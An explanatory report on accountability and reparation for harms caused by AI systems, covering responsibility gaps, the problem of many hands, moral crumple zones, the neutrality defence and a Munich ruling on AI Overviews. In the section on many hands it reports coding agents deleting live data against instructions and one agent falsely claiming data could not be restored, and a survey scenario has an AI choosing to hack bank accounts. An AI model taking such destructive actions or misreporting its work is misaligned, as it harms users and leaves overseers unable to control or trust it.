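# Accountability when AI systems cause harm: apologies, withdrawals, fines, resignations and court claims

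## What accountability and repair mean

An AI system is software that uses patterns in past data to produce a prediction, a text or a decision. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients at risk, banks use them to vet loan applications, and employers use them to sort job candidates. When an AI system harms someone, the company that made it may apologise or withdraw it. A regulator may fine the company, an employer may dismiss an employee, and the person harmed may go to court.

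Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Repair is what others owe the person harmed, which may include money, medical care, an apology or a change in how an organisation works. Either can occur without the other. A regulator can hold a company fully accountable while the person harmed gets nothing, and a company can pay that person a large sum without explaining its conduct.

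### One injury, several parties

Suppose a company trains a model that uses a patient's temperature, blood pressure and blood tests to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital buys the model and runs it on its wards. One night a nurse sees that a feverish patient has a low score and follows the hospital's protocol, which is to recheck patients with low scores in four hours. The patient has sepsis, and by morning has permanent kidney damage. The score was low because a blood test result was late and the software treats missing results as normal. The company's engineers knew this and mentioned it deep in the manual. The hospital had not tested the model on its own records before using it.

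The company is the developer, which designs and trains the system. The hospital is the owner (often called the "deployer" or "operator" in laws), which runs the system for its own purposes. The nurse is the user, who relies on its output.

All three caused the injury, in the sense that a different choice by any of them would probably have spared the patient's kidneys. The infection and the late blood test also caused it. Knowing that someone helped cause the injury does little to settle whether they behaved badly.

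Blame usually also requires control over what one did and enough knowledge of what it might lead to. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, argue that AI weakens both in a hospital, because clinicians have less control as the system does more of the work and know too little when nobody can follow the model's reasoning. The nurse controlled the timing of the next check but did not know about the missing test. The engineers knew about the flaw but had no control over the ward. The hospital's managers seem more to blame, since they could have tested the model, though each may have assumed that a colleague had done it. Perhaps no single person meets both conditions, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

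People may have to answer for a harm even when they are not to blame for it. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Duff (2009) separates answerability from liability and uses the distinction to explain why criminal law has both offences and defences. Once the prosecution has proved the offence, the accused has to answer for it, and a defence is an answer good enough to prevent a conviction. The nurse likewise has to account for that night, and "I followed the protocol and could not see that a test was missing" may be a complete account.

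Duff also distinguishes strict liability from strict answerability, neither of which requires proof of fault. Under strict answerability, the company would have to explain the injury simply because its model was involved, and a good explanation would end the matter. Strict liability would make the company liable even if it had taken every care. Duff finds strict liability in criminal law hard to reconcile with the principle that criminal responsibility should track moral responsibility.

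Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it too can exist without moral blame. Cofone (2025), in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, compares AI with driving. A driver who kept to the speed limit and had working headlights can still be liable for a crash, because courts deciding negligence look back at the driver's conduct as a whole. Similarly, a hospital that had met every regulation on medical software could still be liable for harm to a patient. Conversely, an engineer who ignored a colleague's warning may deserve much of the blame but owe the patient nothing legally. In court, the patient would probably rely on negligence, which requires carelessness, or product liability, which requires a defect.

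### Answering to a forum

Writers on AI have largely borrowed their definition of accountability from the study of government. Mark Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to work out whether the European Union's institutions answered to anybody. He complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

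The process usually has three stages. In the hospital case, a health inspectorate might first require the hospital to hand over its records and explain why it skipped the test. Inspectors would then question the hospital about weaknesses in its account, such as why nobody had read the manual to the end. Finally, they would reach a judgement and perhaps impose a penalty.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include a penalty, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks a sanction must be possible, even if the forum never uses it, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to punish, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be a heavy consequence in itself.

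This definition excludes much of what companies call accountability. If the developer chose to publish a frank technical report on the sepsis model but took no questions, it would be transparent, and the report might be very useful to a regulator or a court. But the developer would not be accountable, because it had no obligation to anyone in particular and nobody could judge its answer. Consulting patients before the launch would not count either. Bovens treats that as participation, which informs a decision before it is made, whereas an actor gives account afterwards (although expecting to do so may make people more careful).

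The hospital case has several forums, which is a weakness. Bagave and colleagues point out that clinicians answer to the hospital and its norms while AI engineers answer to their own organisations, and that no body oversees the whole chain. Patients experience the chain as a single service. The clinician is often held accountable for the final decision, so the nurse may be the most exposed of the three parties despite having had the least say over the software. Bagave and colleagues want developers and clinicians to share accountability for such decisions, but have not yet tested this in practice.

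For now, the actors have to be people and organisations rather than the model itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies almost the same test as Bovens and finds that people too often cannot question AI, discuss its answers or sanction it, though Kun thinks better design and rules could improve this. *No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic about sanctions, arguing that an AI system has no concept of punishment and cannot experience a sanction, so an attempt to hold it accountable is incomplete from the start. That seems right for the sepsis model. The hospital could retrain or delete it, but the hospital and the company would bear any loss. A chatbot that can discuss its own output at length would do better on Kun's first two conditions, but not on sanctions.

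Bovens's definition also gives the victim no fixed role. The inspectorate can question, judge and fine the hospital without involving the patient.

### Five forms of reparation

In international law, the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) gives a fuller list of what victims should receive, naming five forms of reparation.

| Form | What it includes | In the hospital case |
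|---|---|---|
| Restitution | A return to the situation before the violation, such as liberty, a job, a home or property | Impossible for the kidneys; possible for a job lost through the illness |
| Compensation | Payment for damage that can be valued in money, including injury, lost earnings and opportunities, moral damage, and legal and medical costs | Lost wages, treatment costs, a sum for suffering |
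| Rehabilitation | Medical and psychological care, legal and social services | Dialysis, counselling, help with benefit claims |
| Satisfaction | An end to continuing violations, disclosure of the facts, public apology, sanctions on those liable, commemoration | Switching the model off or mending it, a full account of that night, an apology |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Reforms that prevent a recurrence, such as training, codes of conduct and changes in the law | Tests on local records before any model goes live, a warning when a result is missing |

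The General Assembly adopted these principles for gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the law of armed conflict, such as torture, disappearances and mass killing. They are addressed mainly to states and create no new legal duties, so the patient could not sue under them. This report uses them as a checklist for assessing what a company or hospital actually offers.

Two of their provisions suit AI harm unusually well. A person counts as a victim whether or not anyone has identified or convicted the perpetrator, so victims can seek repair before anyone establishes who was to blame. States should also try to set up programmes to help victims when the liable parties cannot or will not pay.

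Satisfaction is the broadest of the five forms. It includes public apology and ending an ongoing violation. If the company apologised to the patient and withdrew the sepsis model, it would have provided two parts of satisfaction but none of the other four forms yet. The General Assembly specified that an apology should acknowledge the facts and accept responsibility, so expressing regret that the patient had "a difficult experience" would fall short.

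Lawyers disagree about whether ending a violation is part of repairing it. The United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, part of the rules on what a state must do after breaking international law, makes stopping the wrong a separate duty from reparation. On that view, a company that withdraws a dangerous system has only begun to do what it should have been doing all along. The commentary on the article also casts doubt on how much an apology can achieve. In the LaGrand case, which arose because the United States had failed to tell German nationals of their right to consular help, the International Court of Justice held that an apology would not be enough if the same failure led to long detention or a severe sentence. The United States would then have to allow a review of the conviction. President Johnson made a similar point about compensation after repeated demonstrations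 against the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, writing that "expressions of regret and compensation are no substitute for adequate protection".

### Moral repair

The list of five forms covers what a victim might receive but doesn't explain why money alone is so often not enough. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker offers an explanation in *Moral Repair* (2006), where she defines moral repair as the process of moving from loss and damage to a situation in which moral relations have regained some stability. Wilburn (2007), reviewing the book, explains that those relations rest on trust and hope, and that trust in this sense is more than a prediction. The patient expected the staff to behave as they should, which included making sure somebody had checked the software, and paying for dialysis does not restore that expectation.

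In Walker's account, repair places a burden on everyone involved. The victim has to live with whatever nobody can undo. The wrongdoer has to accept some shame and do something to compensate. The community has to acknowledge the victim, place responsibility where it belongs and show that its standards still hold. Walker uses the term "normative abandonment" for cases where people ignore the victim or side with the wrongdoer. She counts this as a second injury, as Laitinen explains in a review of *Moral Repair*. A hospital that left the patient's letters unanswered for a year would be inflicting this second injury.

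The best evidence that acknowledgement matters comes from cases far graver than this, several of which Walker (2014) compares in *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations*. The United States gave surviving Japanese Americans whom it had interned during the Second World War $20,000 each, with a presidential letter of apology and an official report that attributed the internment to racism, war hysteria and failed leadership. Many regard this as a success. Japan's Asian Women's Fund offered money to women whom the Japanese army had sexually enslaved, but only 285 accepted. Many others refused because much of the money came from private donors and they did not think the government had plainly accepted blame. These examples are not a controlled comparison, but they fit Walker's claim that reparations must express responsibility as well as transfer something of value. By that standard, a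 company that pays a settlement but formally denies responsibility provides compensation but leaves out a large part of the repair.

Walker's account is harder to apply where nobody seems to be at fault. She defines amends as the acts of people who acknowledge responsibility for a wrong, and in the hospital case there may be no such person. In her later essay, she allows a party to accept responsibility for repairing a wrong it did not commit. The hospital could tell the patient that the harm happened on its ward, with a system it chose, and that it will put things right, without naming a culprit. That might not satisfy a patient who suspects carelessness. If there was no wrong, what the patient receives is closer to insurance or charity than to repair in Walker's sense.

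Wilburn instead criticizes Walker for paying too little attention to whether the wrongdoer improves. An admission of error gives little comfort if the wrongdoer is likely to repeat the error. For a company or a hospital, improving mostly means changing procedures, which brings the argument back to guarantees of non-repetition.

### Repair and punishment

The wrongdoer owes repair to the victim, and the amount depends on what the victim has lost. An authority imposes punishment on the wrongdoer, usually in proportion to how bad the conduct was. If a hospital's insurer compensates a patient in full, the hospital itself may lose little. A regulator's fine punishes the hospital but doesn't help the patient if the money goes to the treasury.

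*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) relates this difference to rival traditions of justice. Punitive justice dominates most legal systems. Restorative justice starts from the needs of the person harmed and relies on acknowledgement, apology and dialogue. Transformative justice aims to change the institutions that allowed the harm. The paper finds that few people have worked out what any of these would require when an AI system causes harm.

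Repair and punishment can overlap. The UN General Assembly classed sanctions against those liable as satisfaction, alongside apology, which makes punishment partly something done for the victim. Walker accepts that proportionate and humane punishment is indispensable, but she leaves open, case by case, whether it repairs anything. If the professional board suspends the nurse, a patient who thinks the nurse was careless may feel vindicated, while a patient who has read the manual may conclude that the hospital has found a scapegoat and be angrier than before.

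## How responsibility for AI harm goes missing

In the hospital case, several people could have prevented the injury, and it was hard to decide how much each was to blame. A different problem arises when everyone has taken care and still nobody could have known what the system would do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would make such cases common and that the usual ways of assigning responsibility could not deal with them.

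### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets that condition. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and anyone who operates it according to the manual takes over control of it.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
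4. Some of the harm it does will therefore be harm that nobody controlled well enough to be fairly held responsible for.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If you burn your house down with one, you are responsible, because everybody knows candles can start fires. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

A lift system in an office tower illustrates the third step most clearly. The system learns traffic patterns by trial and error, so during a week-long conference on the 34th floor it might keep idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to adapt again. One day it strands an executive for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts worked as designed. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the manufacturer could not have removed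 them without removing the learning. Its engineers also could not have predicted the mistake by reading the program, because a neural network stores what it has learned as many numbers that, in Matthias's account, people can only probe with test cases.

Matthias doesn't argue for giving up such machines. Traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs, and most people would not want to do without them. Society therefore has to find new moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

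The third step looks like the weakest. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer can predict how often its lifts will perform badly, but dismisses this in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That seems to require too much foresight. Few people would excuse a firm that blasts rock near a village just because it did not know which window it would break. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but later critics have made it the main one.

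The argument also applies to fewer cases than its fame suggests. The sepsis model had its flaw from its first day on the ward, and its engineers knew about it, so machine learning did not cause whatever went wrong with responsibility in that case.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There was no malfunction or confusion about orders. The aircraft's software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try when the aircraft chose the target.

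Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, and rejects all three. The more a machine acts on goals and beliefs it has formed for itself, the less fair it is to blame the people who built it or sent it out, yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. Sparrow also thinks that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because enemies are owed that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias had treated the responsibility gap as a drawback of machines we will use anyway.

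Sparrow accepts that having a person approve every attack would solve the problem for a while. But he expects armies to abandon this practice, because the pressures that led them to want autonomous weapons will also push them to let the weapons choose targets.

Others think the military can fill the gap itself. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can already settle who is responsible. Either arrangement would give the relatives somebody to question. Punishment is more difficult, because a general who had signed the blank check would go to prison for a killing they neither ordered nor foresaw. That is close to the injustice Matthias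 wanted to avoid, even if the general's consent makes it less unfair.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that many philosophers think they are right to. Robots will be responsible for more and more injuries but are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment, so people will keep looking for a culprit who may not exist. Danaher thinks this "retribution gap" is much harder to close than gaps in liability. That seems right, because a legislature can require a manufacturer or insurer to pay, but it cannot make anyone deserve punishment.

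The danger is that people will punish whichever person or machine is available. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

### Four gaps

So far "responsibility" has mostly meant deserving blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that this meaning is too narrow, and that AI can weaken four kinds of responsibility for different reasons.

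Matthias and Sparrow worried about the *culpability gap*, in which people do something that turns out badly but have a legitimate excuse because they could not have predicted or prevented the result. If this happens often, people have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated.

The *moral accountability gap* concerns the explanations people ordinarily give each other. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it. This matters even if nobody is angry with the doctor. People trust each other partly because they can ask "why?" and get an answer, and someone who expects the question tends to think harder beforehand.

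The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe citizens an explanation of their decisions. Caseworkers who decided benefit claims used to have some discretion and could at least explain how they had used it. When an agency automates those decisions, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whom citizens never meet.

The *active responsibility gap* exists before anything has gone wrong. People who design and use AI ought to prevent it from hurting others, but some don't see this as their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a technology manager who sincerely believes that making life more convenient benefits the public, and that any damage to people's privacy or well-being is somebody else's concern. Others know their duty but cannot carry it out, such as soldiers with too little training to resist pressure from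 superiors to misuse a new weapon.

All four gaps appear in the hospital case. The nurse has a good excuse, and could not have explained the low score to the patient. If the hospital is public, its managers may be unable to explain to an inspectorate how the software reached that score. The engineers who put the warning deep in the manual may have thought that writing it down fulfilled their duty.

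### Many hands and missing evidence

Large organisations had trouble with responsibility long before they used AI. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual seems responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the problem is worse when people and technical components share the work, because each affects what the other does. For example, a nurse might wait four hours to act partly because of a score the software produced.

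AI tends to increase the number of parties that could be responsible for a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose safety depends on its driver, the carmaker, a software company, a machine-learning supplier, data from other drivers, a standards body, a traffic regulator and a licensing agency. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) point out that a firm at the end of a long supply chain may not know everyone who contributed to its components. They also write that engineers tend to argue that they only build the technology and that others decide how to use it, while users argue that they only used it as intended. If several parties might be liable, all of them can escape liability by blaming one another.

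An investigator might find nobody to blame in either a case of many hands or one of Matthias's cases, but the two need different responses. In Matthias's cases, nobody has the knowledge and control needed to prevent the harm, so no phone call would have helped the executive waiting for the lift. With many hands, the knowledge and control exist but are split among different people. A call from the engineers to the ward might have saved the patient's kidneys. Better organisation can therefore help a lot in cases of many hands, for instance by obliging developers to pass on warnings and owners to act on them.

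Sometimes a person is responsible but outsiders cannot prove it. Companies keep their systems secret to protect themselves from competitors and to tie customers to their services. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. In either case, a claimant who has lost benefits gets no explanation.

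In 2023 the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care the patients' doctors had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) recounts the families' allegation that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Only the company's records can settle who made the decisions and on what basis.

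AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, create a new version of the problem because people ask them what happened. In 2025 Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it wiped a database holding records of more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to leave live data alone. When asked about recovery, the agent replied that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin then restored it by hand. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) concludes that companies need logs that record each action as it happens, since an agent's later account of what it did may be false.

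### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The operator is nearest to the accident and easiest to identify, even if they had little control over the system. The nurse is in this position, and so, arguably, was the safety driver whom prosecutors charged over Herzberg's death.

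Medsker and Virmani give an example from Amazon. In December 2025, engineers there assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a defect in a cloud service. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because the engineer involved had broader permissions than appropriate. Amazon required two people to approve changes, but it had designed that rule for human engineers and never extended it to agents.

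Medsker and Virmani go too far when they describe the outage as a failure that no human could have prevented. The engineer may have been unable to stop the deletion once it had started, but someone at Amazon set the permissions and someone could have extended the approval rule. Amazon was right to look for a human error, but it seems to have looked no further than the engineer.

Companies often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will review its decisions. Medsker and Virmani argue that these reviews frequently protect the company more than anybody else, because the reviewer becomes the person who should have caught the mistake. For a real review, they argue, the reviewer needs to know why the system proposes an action and whether it can be reversed, and needs time to think and the ability to stop it. The nurse had no explanation of the low score. Medsker and Virmani add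 that operators spend much of their time correcting small errors, which makes the system look reliable, so people praise the system for good results and blame the operator for bad ones.

The responsibility gap, where no one is blamed, may lead to the crumple zone, where one person is blamed too much. If people want a culprit and the real decisions are hard to trace, the operator is the obvious person to blame.

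### The decision to release

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, and Peter Königs questions whether such gaps would matter much if they existed. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to how the argument for a gap describes AI. Words such as "autonomous" and "decision" suggest an agent with a will of its own, but a machine-learning system consists of data, algorithms, statistics and engineering that people choose how to combine. Kim therefore prefers to call the harm "AI-mediated" rather than "AI-caused". The main difficulty for the law is the old problem of many hands, in which many parties contribute to the harm. If courts and legislators believe that AI is beyond human control, they will miss chances to prevent harm and will fail to hold the right people liable.

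Kim also stresses that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs is known and deterministic. But a process can follow fixed rules and still be too complicated for anyone to predict.

But the sceptics can accept that AI is unpredictable. Suppose a company's engineers don't know what their system will do in some situations, and its directors know this but release it anyway. The directors controlled the release and knew the relevant fact, that the system was unpredictable. Similarly, someone who lets a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground can be responsible for a bite without knowing which child the dog would bite. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this point, although they believe responsibility gaps exist. They think that the manager of a car company and the head of a road safety agency can be culpable if they allow a vehicle onto public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently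 predict its behaviour. Killoran and Park add that full traceability is also rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where investigators still attach responsibility to the decisions people made about design and use.

This is a good reply to Matthias, and it probably closes most of the culpability gap. Three kinds of case remain.

- **The release was reasonable.** One of Matthias's examples is a program that detects lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. It will sometimes give healthy people a terrifying diagnosis, but releasing it may still be the right decision. In a paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Simpson and Müller compare such cases to a bridge that collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Nobody is culpable, and society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but ask who decides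 what counts as reasonable. If engineers do, they may honestly conclude that engineers are never to blame.
- **The blame is for something less serious.** A commander who sent out Sparrow's aircraft might be guilty of recklessness. The soldiers' families would say that somebody murdered prisoners, and recklessness is a different and usually lesser crime.
- **Many people made the decision.** A safety team may have raised doubts that a product manager softened before they reached the board. The question of who released the system can then be as hard to answer as the question of who caused the harm.

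The reply does less to close the other three gaps. A patient can ask someone why the hospital bought the software, but the doctor still cannot explain this particular diagnosis. A citizen whose benefits have stopped can learn which official approved the system but may still be unable to find out why it rejected the claim, especially if the contractor treats the program as a trade secret. These are gaps in moral and public accountability, and pointing to the decision to release the system barely narrows them.

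The threat of blame would only partly encourage active responsibility. If directors expected blame for reckless releases, they would have a reason to be careful, which would help a good deal. But that threat would not give an untrained operator the necessary skills, and it would have little effect on a manager who has never thought of side effects as part of the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that liability rules miss risky conduct that causes no provable harm, and that a rich company may simply pay.

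Their own proposal is "meaningful human control". Among other things, it requires that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person in the chain understands what the system can and cannot do and knows that others may hold them responsible for that action. An organisation could check this before launch. In the hospital, such a check would have shown that nobody on the ward understood what the system could and could not do. The framework still needs testing, and naming a person who lacks real authority would only create another crumple zone.

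### Whom people actually blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people in Britain and the United States assign blame. The first had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

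Blame depended mainly on who chose the crime. In the second study, participants who read that Brown had told the AI to break into the bank rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Others read that he had only asked it to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen hacking. They rated the AI's blame at 74 and Brown's at 50. When the AI also set the goal of getting money, the ratings hardly changed.

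People blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. In their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI told Brown to generate money and he decided to hack the bank. Brown's blame rose to 94, while the AI's was 26.

The fourth study added the developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hack. The developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it to beat competitors. In the other version, Brown made the vague request and went grocery shopping, and the developer had failed to do adequate security tests. The average ratings were as follows.

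| Version | Rating | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | Causality | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| | Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| | Foreseeability | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| User made a vague request | Causality | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| | Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| | Foreseeability | 25 | 61 | 62 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, and in the second they blamed the developer significantly more than the AI. Brown's blame for the vague request was 36, compared with 50 in the earlier study, which had not mentioned a developer. The AI's blame did not change significantly. Different people took part in the two studies and the stories differed in other details, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and Brown's blame for the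 vague request was 28. Participants could give everyone a high score, but they still seemed to blame Brown less when the story involved more people or components, as one would expect from the problem of many hands.

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. The results show that people are willing to blame developers, but Matthias claimed that such blame would be unfair, and a survey cannot settle that. The developer in these stories had also plainly done wrong, by either ignoring a test or failing to test properly. A fairer trial of Matthias's argument would describe a developer who had done everything right. If participants still gave that developer 80 out of 100, the result would seem to support Danaher's prediction more than it refuted the gap.

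The stories also had no owner like the hospital and no employee whose job was to watch the system, so we can learn little from them about crumple zones. It is still interesting that going shopping did so little harm to Brown's reputation.

Participants also gave a good deal of blame to the AI, which cannot pay, apologise or feel ashamed. Scholars have usually treated this as scapegoating that lets humans avoid blame. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be responsible, but think investigators should use people's complaints about AI as clues. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the developer explained too little. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the organisation running the system took too much authority away from its staff. When people call a result simply unacceptable, the fault may lie in the decision to use AI for that purpose at all. Nobody has yet shown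 that sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right people, but it would at least direct them to decisions that humans made.

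## The claim that technology is neutral

When asked who made the decisions behind an AI harm, companies often use the neutrality defence, which is that they only supplied a tool and somebody else chose how to use it. The company in the hospital case could say that its software produced a number and that a nurse decided to wait four hours.

The defence borrows from the neutrality thesis in philosophy, which holds that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its uses have moral value. Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, notes that the thesis comforts inventors because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for the ill effects of their creations. The Society Pages (2012), a sociology site, treats "technology is neutral" and "guns don't kill people" as attempts to deflect moral, legal and political accountability. Many people who repeat these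 slogans may be trying to do that, but their motives don't show that the thesis is false.

### Pitt's argument

Philosophers seldom explicitly defend the thesis that technology is neutral. Heyndels, who surveyed the debate in 2023, names one clear exception, Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014).

Pitt's argument has two parts, the first of which concerns what values are. For Pitt, valuing something means preferring that the world be one way rather than another, and that preference moves people to act. Objects have no preferences, so on this view they have no values. A kitchen knife is the same knife whether someone uses it to cut an onion or a throat.

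The second part of the argument is that even if an object could contain values, it would be unclear which ones it contained or how anybody could find them. For example, politicians, engineers, financiers and builders all contribute to a road bridge, each for their own reasons. Its plans show dimensions and materials, but nobody can point to the values in them. Saying that the bridge contains everyone's values would tell us almost nothing about it.

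Pitt calls technology neutral to keep attention on human choices, not to excuse people. Someone who calls a gun evil or an algorithm racist may stop asking who did what. Kim objected to calling AI "autonomous" for much the same reason.

### Values by design

The best-known argument against neutrality is Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). Its most famous example is a set of road bridges on Long Island, New York. According to a biographer, the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers would struggle to reach his public beach. If so, the bridges kept people out whatever the drivers beneath them intended. Historians have since disputed the story, and Pitt cites a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper whose title lists the bridges among "urban legends".

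Winner also gave the example of a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. It was expensive and suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Each farmer who bought the machine, whatever their reason, contributed to this decline, even if nobody wanted small farmers to fail.

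Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, writing in the same 2014 volume as Pitt, proposed a stricter test: an object embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and its properties allow it to. A sea dike embodies safety, but a kitchen knife doesn't embody murder, because nobody designed it for that. This answers Pitt's question about which values to look for, since one can compare the designers' aims with what the design can do. But the test leaves out harm that nobody intended, so the tomato harvester would not count as biased against small farmers.

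Boaz Miller replied to Pitt in 2021 that talk of values in technology is more than a figure of speech, because objects go on shaping what people can do long after their designers have left. Heyndels finds this reply unconvincing but still thinks technology can be value-laden, because describing something as an artefact requires saying what it is for, and a purpose can be moral or immoral.

Critics of the neutrality claim need only the weaker claim that a design makes some outcomes more likely than others. Pitt could accept that and still hold, probably rightly, that objects don't want anything. Danaher makes the critics' point about guns, which may not kill people by themselves but make a particular kind of killing much more likely. He adds that autonomous weapons can kill by themselves, which makes the comparison with a knife harder to defend.

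### The missing step

Suppose Pitt is entirely right. The neutrality defence still doesn't follow. It goes roughly like this:

1. An object has no values and makes no choices, so it cannot be responsible for harm.
2. If anyone is responsible, it must be a person who made a choice.
3. The user chose to do the thing that led to the harm.
4. So the user is responsible and the maker is not.

The last step assumes that only the user made a choice. If a knife's blade flies off because the manufacturer saved money on rivets, the manufacturer was careless, whether or not knives have values. Pitt's premise that choices belong to people applies to the manufacturer as much as to the cook.

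Courts can usually ignore the philosophical dispute because a judge can find carelessness or a defect without deciding whether objects have values. Victims would also gain little if Pitt were wrong, since a dike that embodies safety can still collapse because its builders used bad clay. Similarly, someone chose how the sepsis model would handle missing results, even though nobody designed it to hurt patients.

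A company in court therefore needs a more specific defence than the claim that technology is neutral. It has to argue that someone else made the choice that led to the harm, or that the law should not hold it liable for its own choice.

### "Users can check"

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to people searching for a Munich publisher. Those who searched for the two together received an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI. It began with "yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps and often changing its name. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies.

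The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the companies to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. Meanwhile, a search on 10 February had produced a similar text. The publishers asked a court for an injunction.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes two kinds of "interferer". A direct interferer is responsible for its own content. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer and has to act once somebody reports an obvious violation. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer because its AI overview drew on other people's pages, users could see the links, and they knew not to trust AI blindly.

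The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) rejected this claim on 28 May. Google's AI overview had worded and ordered its answer differently from the linked pages, and it connected the publishers with companies that none of those pages connected them with. The judges treated the statements as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges accepted that users could check the links, and perhaps knew that they should. But a reader's ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. A newspaper is responsible for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if many people never read the article. The judges also pointed out that an overview would be much less useful than Google claimed if everybody had to verify it.

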